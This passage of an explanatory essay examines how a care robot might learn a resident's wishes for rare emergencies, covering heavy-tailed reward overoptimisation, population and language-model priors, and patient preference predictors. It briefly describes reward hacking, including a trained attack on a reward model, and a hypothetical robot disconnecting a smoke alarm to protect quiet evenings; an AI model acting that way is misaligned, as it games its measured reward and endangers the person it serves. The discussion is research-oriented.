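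Developers usually limit this with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

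Suppose the original model gets a score above t with probability 1/t². Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score and about 0.08 to the KL divergence. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10 to the average, but only about 0.00015 to the divergence. The more extreme the scores, the less divergence is needed for the same gain. If scores followed a standard bell curve instead, those above 1,000 would be so improbable that raising their probability to 1% would add about 5,000 to the divergence. If the extreme scores are errors, the heavy-tailed system can raise its measured reward without limit while doing no more good than the original model, with hardly any increase in the penalty.

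Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so this may not describe ordinary training. They searched for inputs with unusually high scores, and using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 for a gain of less than 0.03. But they note that their reassuring theorem for light tails assumes that errors are unrelated to true quality, which is probably false in practice.

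Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, created heavy tails by raising a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. They used a second, stronger reward model to evaluate the results. Under the KL penalty, the training score kept rising, but the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily, largely prevented the collapse.

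The researchers don't claim that ordinary reward models have heavy tails. In another experiment, though, they trained a model to attack a reward model with strings of tokens that needn't make sense as text. Heavy tails then appeared without any artificial transformation. This suggests that a reward model can look safe on typical outputs and have dangerous extremes that only a determined search will find. (A later section discusses penalties for uncertain rewards.)

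These results are about rare outputs. Optimisation doesn't make the resident more likely to have a heart attack, but it can make emergencies more common if it leads the robot to do something unfamiliar and dangerous. For example, a robot that learned to value undisturbed evenings might disconnect the smoke alarm to make them more likely.

### Small harms and false alarms

Common mistakes can do more harm in total than rare ones. If each ordinary error in the worked example did 50 units of harm instead of 1, the ordinary decisions would cause as much harm as the emergencies. Christiano similarly points out that low-stakes settings can be very dangerous, because a situation can deteriorate through many small changes, none of which people understand. A robot that fetches everything for the resident could gradually leave them unable to walk without ever making a decision that looked like an emergency.

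Focusing on extreme cases can also make a system behave worse in ordinary ones. Suppose engineers make the system so alert that it misses only 1% of emergencies but treats 1% of ordinary situations as emergencies. In a million decisions, the change would prevent about five errors in emergencies and cause about 10,000 false alarms. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and an emergency error does 10,000, the change prevents 49,000 units of harm and causes 10,000. But if an emergency error does only 100 units of harm, the change prevents 490 units and still causes 10,000, so the less alert system would be better overall. Even in the first case, the benefit would be smaller if residents got tired of the alarms and switched the robot off.

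ChatGPT Health made errors in both directions. TechTarget reports a 35% failure rate on non-urgent cases, where the likely mistake is to send someone to a doctor unnecessarily. If 1,000 people with minor complaints use such a tool for every person with an emergency, and it misses half the emergencies, that rate would mean 700 needless alarms for each missed emergency. The missed emergencies would do more harm in total only if each were more than 700 times as bad as a needless alarm. That is plausible for ketoacidosis, but the total harms from the two kinds of error are much closer than the 98% figure suggests.

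Both objections are good reasons to judge rare cases by the harm they involve rather than assume they matter most. The argument still holds where a mistake can kill someone, but the objections make it much weaker elsewhere.

### Agreement about emergencies

A more serious objection to preference learning is that people mostly want the same things in an emergency. Almost everyone who is choking wants to breathe. The system is then uncertain mainly about facts, such as whether the person is choking or coughing, and better inference about preferences wouldn't help.

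The Mount Sinai study supports this. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* explains that the researchers compared the tool's advice with a consensus of physicians, based on guidelines from 56 medical societies. The tool misjudged how urgent the cases were, and knowing more about what each patient valued would not have corrected that. It also misjudged evidence in edge cases, where it was much more likely to recommend less urgent care when friends or family played down the symptoms.

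Suppose that people agree in nine of the ten emergencies in the worked example, and that the system now gets all the facts right and always does what most people want. It would make one error instead of five, so most of the original harm came from getting facts wrong. If that one error still does 10,000 units of harm, it accounts for 91% of the total that remains, but if it does only 100, it accounts for 9%. How much preferences matter therefore depends on how bad it is to give someone the treatment most people would want when that person wants something else.

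Unwanted emergency treatment is very bad for some people. Many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions even when they will probably die without one, because they believe that God forbids them. Some people with advanced illnesses refuse resuscitation because they dread surviving with severe brain damage. A perfect diagnosis doesn't help a system serve these patients, because it leads to the treatment they reject. An unwanted ambulance is a much smaller error for someone who merely dislikes hospitals and would be glad a week later to be alive.

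People also disagree about triage, the choice of whom to treat first when there isn't enough care for everyone. Doctors with one ventilator and three patients may disagree about whether to give it to the patient most likely to survive, the one in most immediate danger or the youngest. More medical knowledge wouldn't settle this, because they may disagree even when they agree on each patient's chances.

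Standard reward models handle such disagreement badly. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a reply that sends an ambulance and 5% prefer one that respects a refusal. The usual model turns this into a single difference in reward of ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, in favour of the ambulance. It would learn the same difference from raters who all wanted the ambulance but clicked the wrong button 5% of the time. A system that maximises this reward sends the ambulance every time, including to people who would refuse it.

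Liu and colleagues describe models that allow raters to differ, often by giving each a number for how reliably their choices follow a shared reward. In such a model, someone who consistently refuses blood looks like an unreliable rater. Other models learn a separate reward for each person or group, but Liu and colleagues note that statisticians must first decide whether to estimate an average, a group's preferences or an individual's. For the resident on the floor, the individual's preference is the one that matters.

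## Priors over preferences

The odds of 19 to 1 that the resident wants to be saved are so far unexplained. The 40 refusals leave them unchanged, so the robot's decision depends on a number that its designers chose. They could base that number on other people's preferences, the state of the resident's home, what a language model has learned from text, or moral principles.

### Learning from other people

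A hierarchical model treats each person's preferences as a draw from a distribution that covers a whole population. The system estimates this distribution from everyone's data together. It then estimates each individual's preferences by combining that person's own data with the population average, which gets more weight when there is less personal data. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give the formula for numerical data. For a single preference, it comes to:

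estimate = (1 − B) × own average + B × population average

B = 1 / (1 + n × τ² / σ²)

Here n is the number of observations of the person, τ measures how much people differ from each other, and σ measures how much one person's answers vary by chance.

Suppose a robot asks residents about hypothetical emergencies and scores each answer, positive if the resident wants rescue and negative if not. The population average is 6, τ is 4 and σ is 8. The table shows what the robot would conclude about a typical resident, whose answers average 8, and an unusual one, whose answers average −6.

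| Answers from the resident | Weight on the population average (B) | Estimate for the typical resident | Estimate for the unusual resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −3.6 |

The estimate for the typical resident is never off by more than 2. For the unusual resident, the initial error is 12, and after one clear refusal the robot would still conclude that this resident wants to be rescued. The estimate becomes negative only after five such refusals. Pulling every estimate towards the average reduces the total error because most people are close to the average, but it increases the error for people who are far from it.

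Liu and Zhang compared several models on the yogurt purchases of 98 shoppers, who chose among four brands. A model that assumed everyone had the same tastes predicted 47.6% of later purchases correctly. (*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likens learning one reward model for everybody to inventing a single user with average preferences.) A hierarchical model predicted 74.5% correctly overall, but only 62% for shoppers with 5 to 10 recorded purchases, compared with 95% for those with more than 40.

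A different kind of model, pretrained on synthetic data, did slightly better overall than the hierarchical model. On a finer measure of accuracy, five shoppers accounted for about 91% of its advantage. This fits Liu and Zhang's explanation that the hierarchical model distorts its estimates for atypical shoppers.

None of the 40 refusals counts as an observation about survival, so n is zero for the resident on the floor and the estimate is the population average.

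The formula assumes that the population follows a bell curve, but people who reject all rescue may be a separate group. Suppose 95% of residents have a true value of 8 and 5% have a true value of −8. Four answers averaging −6, which left the bell-curve estimate at 0, would now give odds of about 21 to 1 that the resident is in the smaller group. By including such groups in the prior, a designer who expects them can identify unusual people much sooner, but still needs some relevant answers from them.

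Other people's data can also make ordinary choices more informative. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied a hierarchical model to the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. The model learned which values tend to go together. For example, a culture that values infancy highly probably also values pregnancy highly.

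Kim and colleagues fitted the model to eight answers from each respondent and used it to predict five more. Its predictions improved as they increased the number of respondents from 4 to 128. A version that treated each respondent separately didn't improve, because its predictions for one person didn't draw on anyone else's answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses similar correlations when questioning a new user, so that one answer changes the estimates of preferences the user hasn't been asked about.

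Suppose a survey of 1,000 residents finds that 950 want to be rescued in an emergency and 50 don't. Of the 950, 190 always refuse doctors for minor complaints. Of the 50, 30 do. Among residents who always refuse, the odds of wanting rescue are then 190 to 30, or about 6 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 among all residents. The 40 refusals are now evidence about wishes for rescue, but only because the survey connects the two.

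The survey would have to ask about emergencies, which means relying on hypothetical answers or on people who survived one. It also has to cover people like the resident. If it left out a religious community that refuses certain treatments, the robot would be wrong about that community however many other people took part. (The next section covers attempts to predict patients' wishes from population data.)

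### Learning from the state of the home

People's homes contain evidence of what they want. In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) give the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most visitors would be careful not to knock it down, even if they had never seen one before, because someone must have worked hard to build it.

In 2019, Shah and others turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. Nobody has told the robot to avoid it, but Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The best explanation of the unbroken vase is that she wants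 it intact.

The algorithm needs a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and a model of how actions change the room. It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the weight Alice puts on each feature.
2. Consider everything Alice might have done before the robot arrived, and calculate how likely someone with those weights would be to leave the room as it is now.
3. Adjust the weights to make the present state more likely, and repeat.
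4. Add the resulting reward function to the reward for the task that Alice has set.

The researchers tested this in small simulated worlds. In one, the robot avoided the vase. In another, a toy train moved along a track. A simpler rule that penalised any change made the robot break the train immediately to keep it in place, but with the new algorithm the robot left the train alone. The robot also learned to pick apples after finding two in a basket that had started out empty.

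The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have behaved the same way whether or not she cared about the vase, so the algorithm gave it a weight near zero and the robot broke it. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, and left the vase intact.

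This failure is much like the problem with rare emergencies. An undamaged object is good evidence only if there were many chances to damage it. Suppose a careless person has a 1% chance of breaking a vase each time they walk past, and a careful person has a 0.01% chance. If the vase is still intact after 1,000 walks, the odds that the person is careful rise by a factor of about 21,000. Now suppose a careless person has a 0.2% chance of a house fire each year, and a careful person has a 0.1% chance. If the house is still standing after 30 years, the odds that the person is careful rise by a factor of only 1.03.

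Even the resident's decades of survival are only weak evidence that they would want medical rescue. Survival suggests some care, such as looking before crossing the road, but someone who rejects all medical rescue would take the same care.

The home may contain objects that someone put there in case of an emergency. Like other precautions, a fire extinguisher or a pendant alarm leaves it unclear whether that person thought an emergency was likely or cared a lot about the outcome. A signed refusal of resuscitation on the fridge would be much better evidence, but the robot would learn from it by reading it, without needing to simulate the past.

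The original algorithm has to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Lindner and Shah describe a successor that samples likely pasts instead. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the successor learned to make the cheetah balance, though its head sometimes touched the ground. They say the simple models they used are unlikely to work for real robots, but expect better ones to help. They also see promise in using the method to learn safety constraints, such as not breaking vases. This seems to be its most natural use, because a well-kept home is better evidence of what a robot should leave alone than of what it should do in a crisis.

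### Language models as sources of priors

Language models learn from text about fires, strokes and rescues, including many kinds of event that a home robot will never observe. Designers can use a language model to estimate which features matter to people, or how much weight people put on them.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used a language model to identify features that don't matter. In their setup, a person teaches a robot by demonstration but can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot then asks the person to choose between pairs of movements. A standard system starts from what the demonstrations seemed to show, so it has to use its early questions to correct misleading lessons about distance from people.

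Merker and colleagues built an informed prior that keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, favours no value over another for poorly taught features, and holds the weights of irrelevant features, such as the distance from an apple on the table, close to zero. To identify the irrelevant features, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ten times whether each feature was relevant and took the majority answer. The robot then chooses the questions that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty, which are mainly about the poorly taught features.

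In simulations with two tasks and 20 combinations of poorly taught features, the informed prior led to rewards 13.0% higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

In a user study, twelve people then each tried all four combinations of an informed or uninformed prior, with or without an explanation of which feature to focus on. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The informed prior and the explanation each significantly improved what the robot learned, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Explanations also reduced participants' reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale.

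The study was small, and it tested the method under favourable conditions. The researchers told participants what the robot's goal should be, so the study measured how well the robot could learn an assigned goal. They also gave the robot perfect information about which features it had been taught poorly.

The language model's contribution was fairly modest. In the simulations, a prior that used only the model's judgements about which features were irrelevant beat the standard method but did worse than the full informed prior. This suggests that much of the gain came from discarding misleading inferences. The informed prior also contains no information about how much people care about the features on which the data give little information. It relies on the person's answers for that, which a resident who has collapsed can't give.

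The instructions to the language model would cause a further problem in rare emergencies. The model was told to call a feature relevant only if ignoring it "would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome", and to treat unclear cases as irrelevant. This is sensible for moving a cup around a table. But ignoring a feature that matters once in ten years would rarely lead to a bad outcome, so the same instructions could push the feature's weight towards zero. A designer interested in emergencies would have to ask instead whether ignoring the feature could ever lead to disaster.

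*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) also used a language model to select features. GPT-4o labelled each of 19 numbers describing a scene as relevant or irrelevant to an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The researchers then trained the reward model with a penalty for responding to changes in the numbers labelled irrelevant. They preferred this to deleting those numbers, which would lose useful information whenever GPT-4o mislabelled a relevant one. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier ones that combined language with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations.

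In the resident's case, a language model could suggest considerations that a designer might have left out, such as the chance of severe disability, religious objections to treatment or a wish to die at home. Including them would make extrapolation safer, but wouldn't show how much weight the resident gives each one.

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, asked a language model directly for the weights, such as how many Swiss francs a particular commuter would pay to save an hour of travel. They converted the answers into the mean of a prior and gave it a fixed, fairly wide spread. They tested this prior on seven datasets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Before the system had seen any of a person's choices, it predicted them better than an uninformed prior by 5 to 40 percentage points.

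Arcanjo and colleagues also measured how many people a designer would have to survey for a hierarchical model to produce a prior as good as the language model's. They found that it would take between about 6 and 40 people, on a measure that takes confidence into account. On most datasets, the language model did about as well without any information about the individual, so most of its value came from general knowledge about such choices. This knowledge is useful to a designer who has no survey data, but it doesn't help much in identifying unusual people.

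The language model was also far too confident. The researchers had to make its plausible range for each answer about 16 times wider before the system learned as quickly as it did with their fixed spread. If a language model estimated that 4% to 6% of residents would reject rescue, the same widening would extend the range down to zero and up to 21%, and at 21% the odds that a resident wants rescue are less than 4 to 1. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to emergencies. The researchers could detect the overconfidence by checking predictions against people's choices, which a designer can't do for an emergency that hasn't happened.

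Written accounts of emergencies probably favour survivors, as pooled records do, so a language model may also underestimate how many people would refuse help.

### Moral principles as priors

A designer can also start from a rule, such as putting life before property. As a prior, this rule gives a very low probability to any reward function that ranks possessions above survival. It can correct a serious bias in ordinary data. If a resident constantly tells the robot to be careful with the piano, the record might contain hundreds of choices about the piano and none about survival. A system that penalises unnecessary weights could then learn that the piano matters a great deal and survival not at all. In a fire, it might protect the piano instead of the resident, which almost everyone would want the rule to prevent.

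The collapse is harder because the principles conflict. Saving life favours calling an ambulance, while respecting a person's refusal might favour leaving them alone. A rule about life and property doesn't settle how to rank life against autonomy. Someone has to decide that, and people disagree about it.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, chosen mainly by how often they were cited. Of these papers, 91% didn't name a particular group whose values the system should follow. 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, while only 9% treated principles as the basis of values.

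*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) criticises proposals to build ethical machines by combining people's answers to moral dilemmas, because a preference isn't necessarily right just because most people share it. This objection is strong if the designer uses the combined answers to justify a rule for everyone. It is weaker if the designer only wants to predict what a particular resident would want, since a widely shared principle is evidence of that resident's views when the robot has little other information about them.

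The difference between a prediction and a rule matters when the robot gets new information. Suppose it learns that the resident is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. A robot that used "save life" as a prediction should now expect the resident to refuse blood, while one that used it as a rule would still favour a transfusion.

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the evidence. Suppose the odds start at 19 to 1 in favour of rescue, and the resident has signed a statement rejecting all rescue. If such a statement is 10,000 times more likely under the blanket-refusal hypothesis, the odds become about 526 to 1 against rescue. But if the designer had ruled out blanket refusal on principle by giving it a prior of zero, the statement would have no effect.

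### The objection that a prior imposes on the person

Most priors are provisional, because a person's own choices eventually outweigh them. With a rare emergency, a person may never make the relevant choices. The resident who rejects all rescue could live with the robot for years, refuse a doctor every week, and still, after collapsing, be treated according to what other people want. It seems wrong to call this learning the resident's preferences, because the robot has assumed them and cannot discover from ordinary behaviour that it is mistaken.

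The usual reply is that every response, including doing nothing, involves such an assumption. Suppose rescuing someone who doesn't want it is k times as bad as letting someone who wants rescue die. Doing nothing then minimises expected harm only if the odds that the resident wants rescue are below k to 1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a robot that does nothing acts as if most residents would refuse. If the odds that the resident wants rescue are 19 to 1, doing nothing is better only if an unwanted rescue is more than 19 times as bad as an unwanted death.

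Using an uninformed prior doesn't avoid the problem either. A robot that gives both hypotheses equal probability assumes that half of all residents reject rescue, which is a strong claim. Even in choices about travel, a prior that seems neutral can favour some options. In Arcanjo and colleagues' tests, the uninformed prior correctly predicted Swiss travellers' choices 25.8% of the time, while random guessing would have been right 35% of the time. The prior was centred on zero for every preference, but averaging predictions over it favoured options with extreme features.

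The resident may also not share the principle that it is worse to force help on people than to fail to help them. Someone might use this principle to defend doing nothing without any belief about the resident's wishes. It is a serious moral position, but a resident who wants to be saved would die because of it.

The reply shows that designers can't avoid making an assumption, but some assumptions are easier to defend than others. For example, a prior based on a careful survey of similar people is more defensible than a zero left over from a penalty on large weights. It also matters how easily the resident can overrule the prior. One clear statement could do so where forty refusals over colds can't, unless the designer has given the resident's view a probability of zero. Residents need to know about the prior to correct it, so a designer who relies on a prior about rescue has good reason to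 tell them about it before an emergency.

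## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

Doctors face the robot's problem whenever a patient arrives unconscious and somebody has to decide about treatment. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when a key medical decision came up. Researchers have measured for decades how often families guess such patients' wishes correctly, and have recently begun to test whether statistical models do better.

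Surveys of people's wishes can also give a designer better starting odds than a guess. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 1,469 people in Switzerland aged 58 or over about whether they would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. Only 65.2% said yes, which is odds of less than 2 to 1, whereas the robot's designers assumed 19 to 1. The two questions differ, since someone can refuse resuscitation and still want an ambulance for a stroke. But the survey gives designers a reason not to assume that nearly everybody wants the same thing when their life is in danger.

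### Substituted judgement and advance directives

A surrogate is a person who decides for a patient who cannot decide. Funer and Hempeler describe three standards that surrogates should apply in order. If the patient expressed a wish about the treatment in advance, the surrogate follows it. If not, the surrogate uses substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made, based on the patient's values, past choices and remarks. If that information is also missing, the surrogate chooses what is in the patient's best interests, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer.

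In an advance directive, people who can still make decisions give instructions about their future treatment or name someone to decide for them. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who argue that writing a directive is itself a choice, much like signing a will, and that it is a mistake to treat it as just one more piece of evidence about what the patient would choose. A confident prediction that the patient would by now have chosen differently therefore doesn't cancel an instruction in the way that better evidence can outweigh weaker evidence.

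Directives often fail to help. Most people never write one, and those who do may write something too vague to apply. An instruction to withhold life support "if there is no hope of recovery" is little use to a doctor who puts the chance of recovery at one in ten. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) also note in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* that clinicians frequently can't get at forms that patients completed elsewhere, and that many people don't know they can update theirs.

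A harder problem is that the right instruction can depend on facts nobody knows yet. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 people from the same Swiss survey whose partners had also taken part. Of these, 63.3% would want resuscitation in their current state of health. But 94.6% would forgo all life-prolonging measures if an accident, stroke or heart attack left them incapacitated and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain capacity. So at least 58% gave both answers.

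Choosing resuscitation while rejecting life-prolonging treatment can be consistent, although Meier and colleagues call it an inconsistency, because the questions describe different situations. Someone could sensibly want doctors to restart their heart, and then to stop treatment if their brain turned out to be badly damaged. But whoever finds the patient on the floor can't tell which situation the patient is in.

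Directives can also rest on false beliefs. The Swiss survey asked how likely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after resuscitation outside a hospital. The true figure in Switzerland is below 8%, but only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct range, 0 to 25%. After adjustment for age, health and other characteristics, those respondents were 18 percentage points more likely than the rest to refuse resuscitation. As with smoke alarms, people's choices about resuscitation reflect both what they want and what they believe about the odds.

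If the false belief caused the whole difference, correcting it would cut the share who want resuscitation from 65% to about 49%. The belief may not explain the whole difference, because people who know the odds could differ in other ways, such as having worked in a hospital. But Meier and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which most patients declined resuscitation after staff explained the chance of survival.

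Patients' wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only about 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable over time. A surrogate who remembered everything the patient had said, and assumed it still held, would be wrong about three preferences in ten.

### How often surrogates are right

Researchers usually test surrogates by giving a patient and a surrogate the same hypothetical scenarios. The patient says what they would want, the surrogate predicts the answer, and the researchers count the matches. The most commonly quoted figure comes from a systematic review of studies conducted between 1966 and 2005, which, as Meier and colleagues report it, found that surrogates were wrong about 32% of the time. Prince and colleagues put the error rate between a third and a half.

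Surrogates mispredict patients' wishes partly because they project their own preferences onto the patient. In the research that Meier and colleagues review, discussing the subject beforehand made surrogates less likely to admit that they didn't know, but did not clearly make them more accurate. Surrogates may still predict better than doctors do.

A surrogate who is right 68% of the time on yes-or-no questions does considerably better than random guessing, which is right half the time, though some ethicists describe surrogates as hardly better than that. A tougher comparison is with a rule that always gives the most common answer, whoever the patient is. The data from the Swiss couples allow a rough version of that comparison for three treatments.

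| Decision | Partners who gave a wrong answer | Errors from always giving the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation | 27.3% | 36.7% |
| Life-prolonging measures when recovery is unlikely | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms | 30.4% | 40.9% |

The partners appear more accurate than the rule on two of the three decisions, but they had the advantage of being allowed to answer "I have no idea", which the rule could not do. On the third, life-prolonging measures, 81.3% of partners were right, while the rule would have been right for 94.6%.

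Subtracting the 81.3% from the partners' average score of 1.9 out of 3 suggests that they were right about 54% of the time on the other two decisions, if "no idea" counts as wrong. Among partners who gave an answer, the figure was about 65%, compared with 61% for the majority rule. So the claim about random guessing holds only if "no idea" counts as a wrong guess. It is more accurate to say that partners who gave an answer did only slightly better than the majority rule, although they had often lived with the patient for decades.

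Partners also overrated themselves. More than 80% thought they knew the other's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. Their confidence did carry some information. Those who said "very well" got about half a decision more right, out of three, than those who said "not very well" or "not at all". A robot that telephones a daughter could therefore learn something by asking how sure she is. (Whether a 68% accurate answer is worth waiting for belongs with the discussion of asking a person.)

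### The patient preference predictor

In 2014 the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in hypothetical conditions, and record their age, religion, education, health and general attitudes. When a patient lost capacity, a model would predict the patient's wishes from the answers of people with similar characteristics. Those answers would serve as a prior of the kind hierarchical models learn from a population.

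Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the prediction. Clinicians and surrogates could use it to aid their discussions. It could also be a weak default, which applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default, which applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey of 1,169 people, of whom 78.9% would support using a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would oppose it. But when Refolo and colleagues reviewed 16 academic publications on predictors that use AI, they found more arguments against such predictors than for them.

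The most common ethical objection, based on autonomy, is that a prediction drawn from other people's answers ignores the patient's own reasons, even when it is correct. Patients may also care about how the decision is made. If a woman wants her son to decide for her, even if he gets it wrong, using a more accurate model instead would go against her wishes. This objection seems decisive in her case, but it doesn't apply to someone who would prefer the more accurate prediction.

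Eleven years later, Starke and colleagues built the first such predictor to use machine learning, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 participants in the Swiss part of the same European survey to train three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation. The first model used only demographic data. The second used information that a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences.

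All three models predicted the answers better than the participants' partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds of testing, each on a different held-back fifth of the data. Starke and colleagues conclude that this matches or exceeds typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy.

### What 70.6% accuracy is worth

The majority rule is the natural baseline here too. If about 65% of older Swiss people want resuscitation, always predicting yes is right about 65% of the time. The machine-learning model uses information about the person and reaches 70.6%, a gain of five or six percentage points. That gain is approximate because the samples overlap without being identical, but it is much smaller than the model's advantage over a coin toss.

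Accuracy also gives equal weight to the two possible mistakes. Take 1,000 people, of whom 652 want resuscitation and 348 don't. Resuscitating everybody gets 652 cases right. Suppose that following a model's predictions gets 706 right, by sparing 150 people resuscitation they didn't want and denying it to 96 who did. (This split is invented, and many others would give the same accuracy.) If denying wanted resuscitation is more than about 1.6 times as bad as imposing it on someone who didn't want it, resuscitating everybody does less harm.

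Both scores measure agreement with answers that people gave in calm conditions, on paper, about an event that hadn't happened to them. Nobody has compared the model's predictions with what the same people would choose during a cardiac arrest, and hypothetical and real choices can differ greatly. The survey question also offered only resuscitation or no resuscitation, without mentioning comfort care, so some respondents may have said yes because the alternative sounded like abandonment.

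The false beliefs about survival matter even more, because predictions are checked against answers that depend on them. A perfect predictor of these answers would reproduce the wishes of people who thought resuscitation usually works. If informed people are split about evenly, a predictor could score well on the survey and still be wrong about what many patients would want if they knew the odds.

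Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that predictions are hard to check whatever the method. There may be no record of what the patient thought, and the patient can't confirm a prediction while incapacitated, or ever if they die without treatment. The illness may also have changed the views of patients who recover. Earp and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare surrogates and models on the same hypothetical scenarios. They also recommend asking people shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, again after they recover, which would at least bring the test closer to the real decision.

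### A model of one person

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), by the ethicist Brian Earp and colleagues, tries to answer the objection about autonomy. It proposes the P4, a language model that engineers would fine-tune (train further) on material from a single patient. This could include emails, blog posts, social media, medical records and the patient's answers to hypothetical choices. Earp and colleagues think of the result as a "digital psychological twin" that doctors could question about treatment.

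By April 2026 the group had not finished a prototype of this design, but other researchers had tested parts of the idea. Sim and colleagues had 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, train an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them. The participants worked through five scenarios:

- a treatable infection;
- incurable cancer, with one or two years to live;
- being bedbound after chemotherapy;
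- long dependency in a nursing home, with worries about the cost;
- the last weeks of life, with relatives who disagree.

The agent and the participants agreed on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore's medical school, gives the same figure for an "early prototype" but cites the same study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

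With so few decisions, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 77% to 93%, and the range is even wider because each person supplied five of the decisions. The majority rule could also do very well on scenarios like these. If 14 of the 15 people wanted resuscitation for the infection and 14 refused it in the last weeks of life, the rule would predict 28 of those 30 decisions correctly without using any information about the individuals.

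The participants also trained the agent and judged its decisions in the same workshop, whereas a real agent might have to act years later. Suppose it matches 86.7% of a person's answers today, and that 30% of the answers have reversed by the time anyone needs it. If the reversals are independent of the agent's mistakes, it will match only about 65% of the later answers. Some participants wanted to use the agent to think through their own wishes, while others would let it act as a proxy if a human approved the decision.

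More data about a person may improve predictions only up to a point. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports tests in which GPT-4 saw some of a patient's choices between treatments and predicted others. Accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, and then levelled off. In two other experiments accuracy averaged about 70%, and it was higher when the options differed more obviously. Cheng considers GPT-4's accuracy comparable to that of surrogates.

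### Marchegiani's dilemma

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Beatrice Marchegiani of the University of Oxford argues that the whole approach is mistaken. According to Marchegiani, a personal predictor has to be accurate and base its answer on the patient's own expressed values, since otherwise it is no improvement on a predictor that uses other people's. The patient's digital records either contain evidence that bears on the decision or they don't.

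If the patient's writings do address the emergency, for example in a message to a friend about never wanting to live on a ventilator, the family can read the message and doesn't need the predictor. The predictor is also less informative than the message, because fine-tuning discards the date, recipient and tone. A joke from 15 years ago can then count as much as a serious letter from last month. Earp and colleagues had suggested giving the most significant material extra weight during training. Marchegiani replies that anyone who knows which material is significant can read it themselves.

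If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, based on patterns from its original training on other people's text. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned a correlation between ordering Chinese food, watching horror films and refusing life support after brain damage. Even if such a model predicted the patient's choice correctly, its prediction would not be based on the patient's values. And because the model has learned to write like the patient, a distressed family could easily mistake the familiar style for evidence of what the patient would want.

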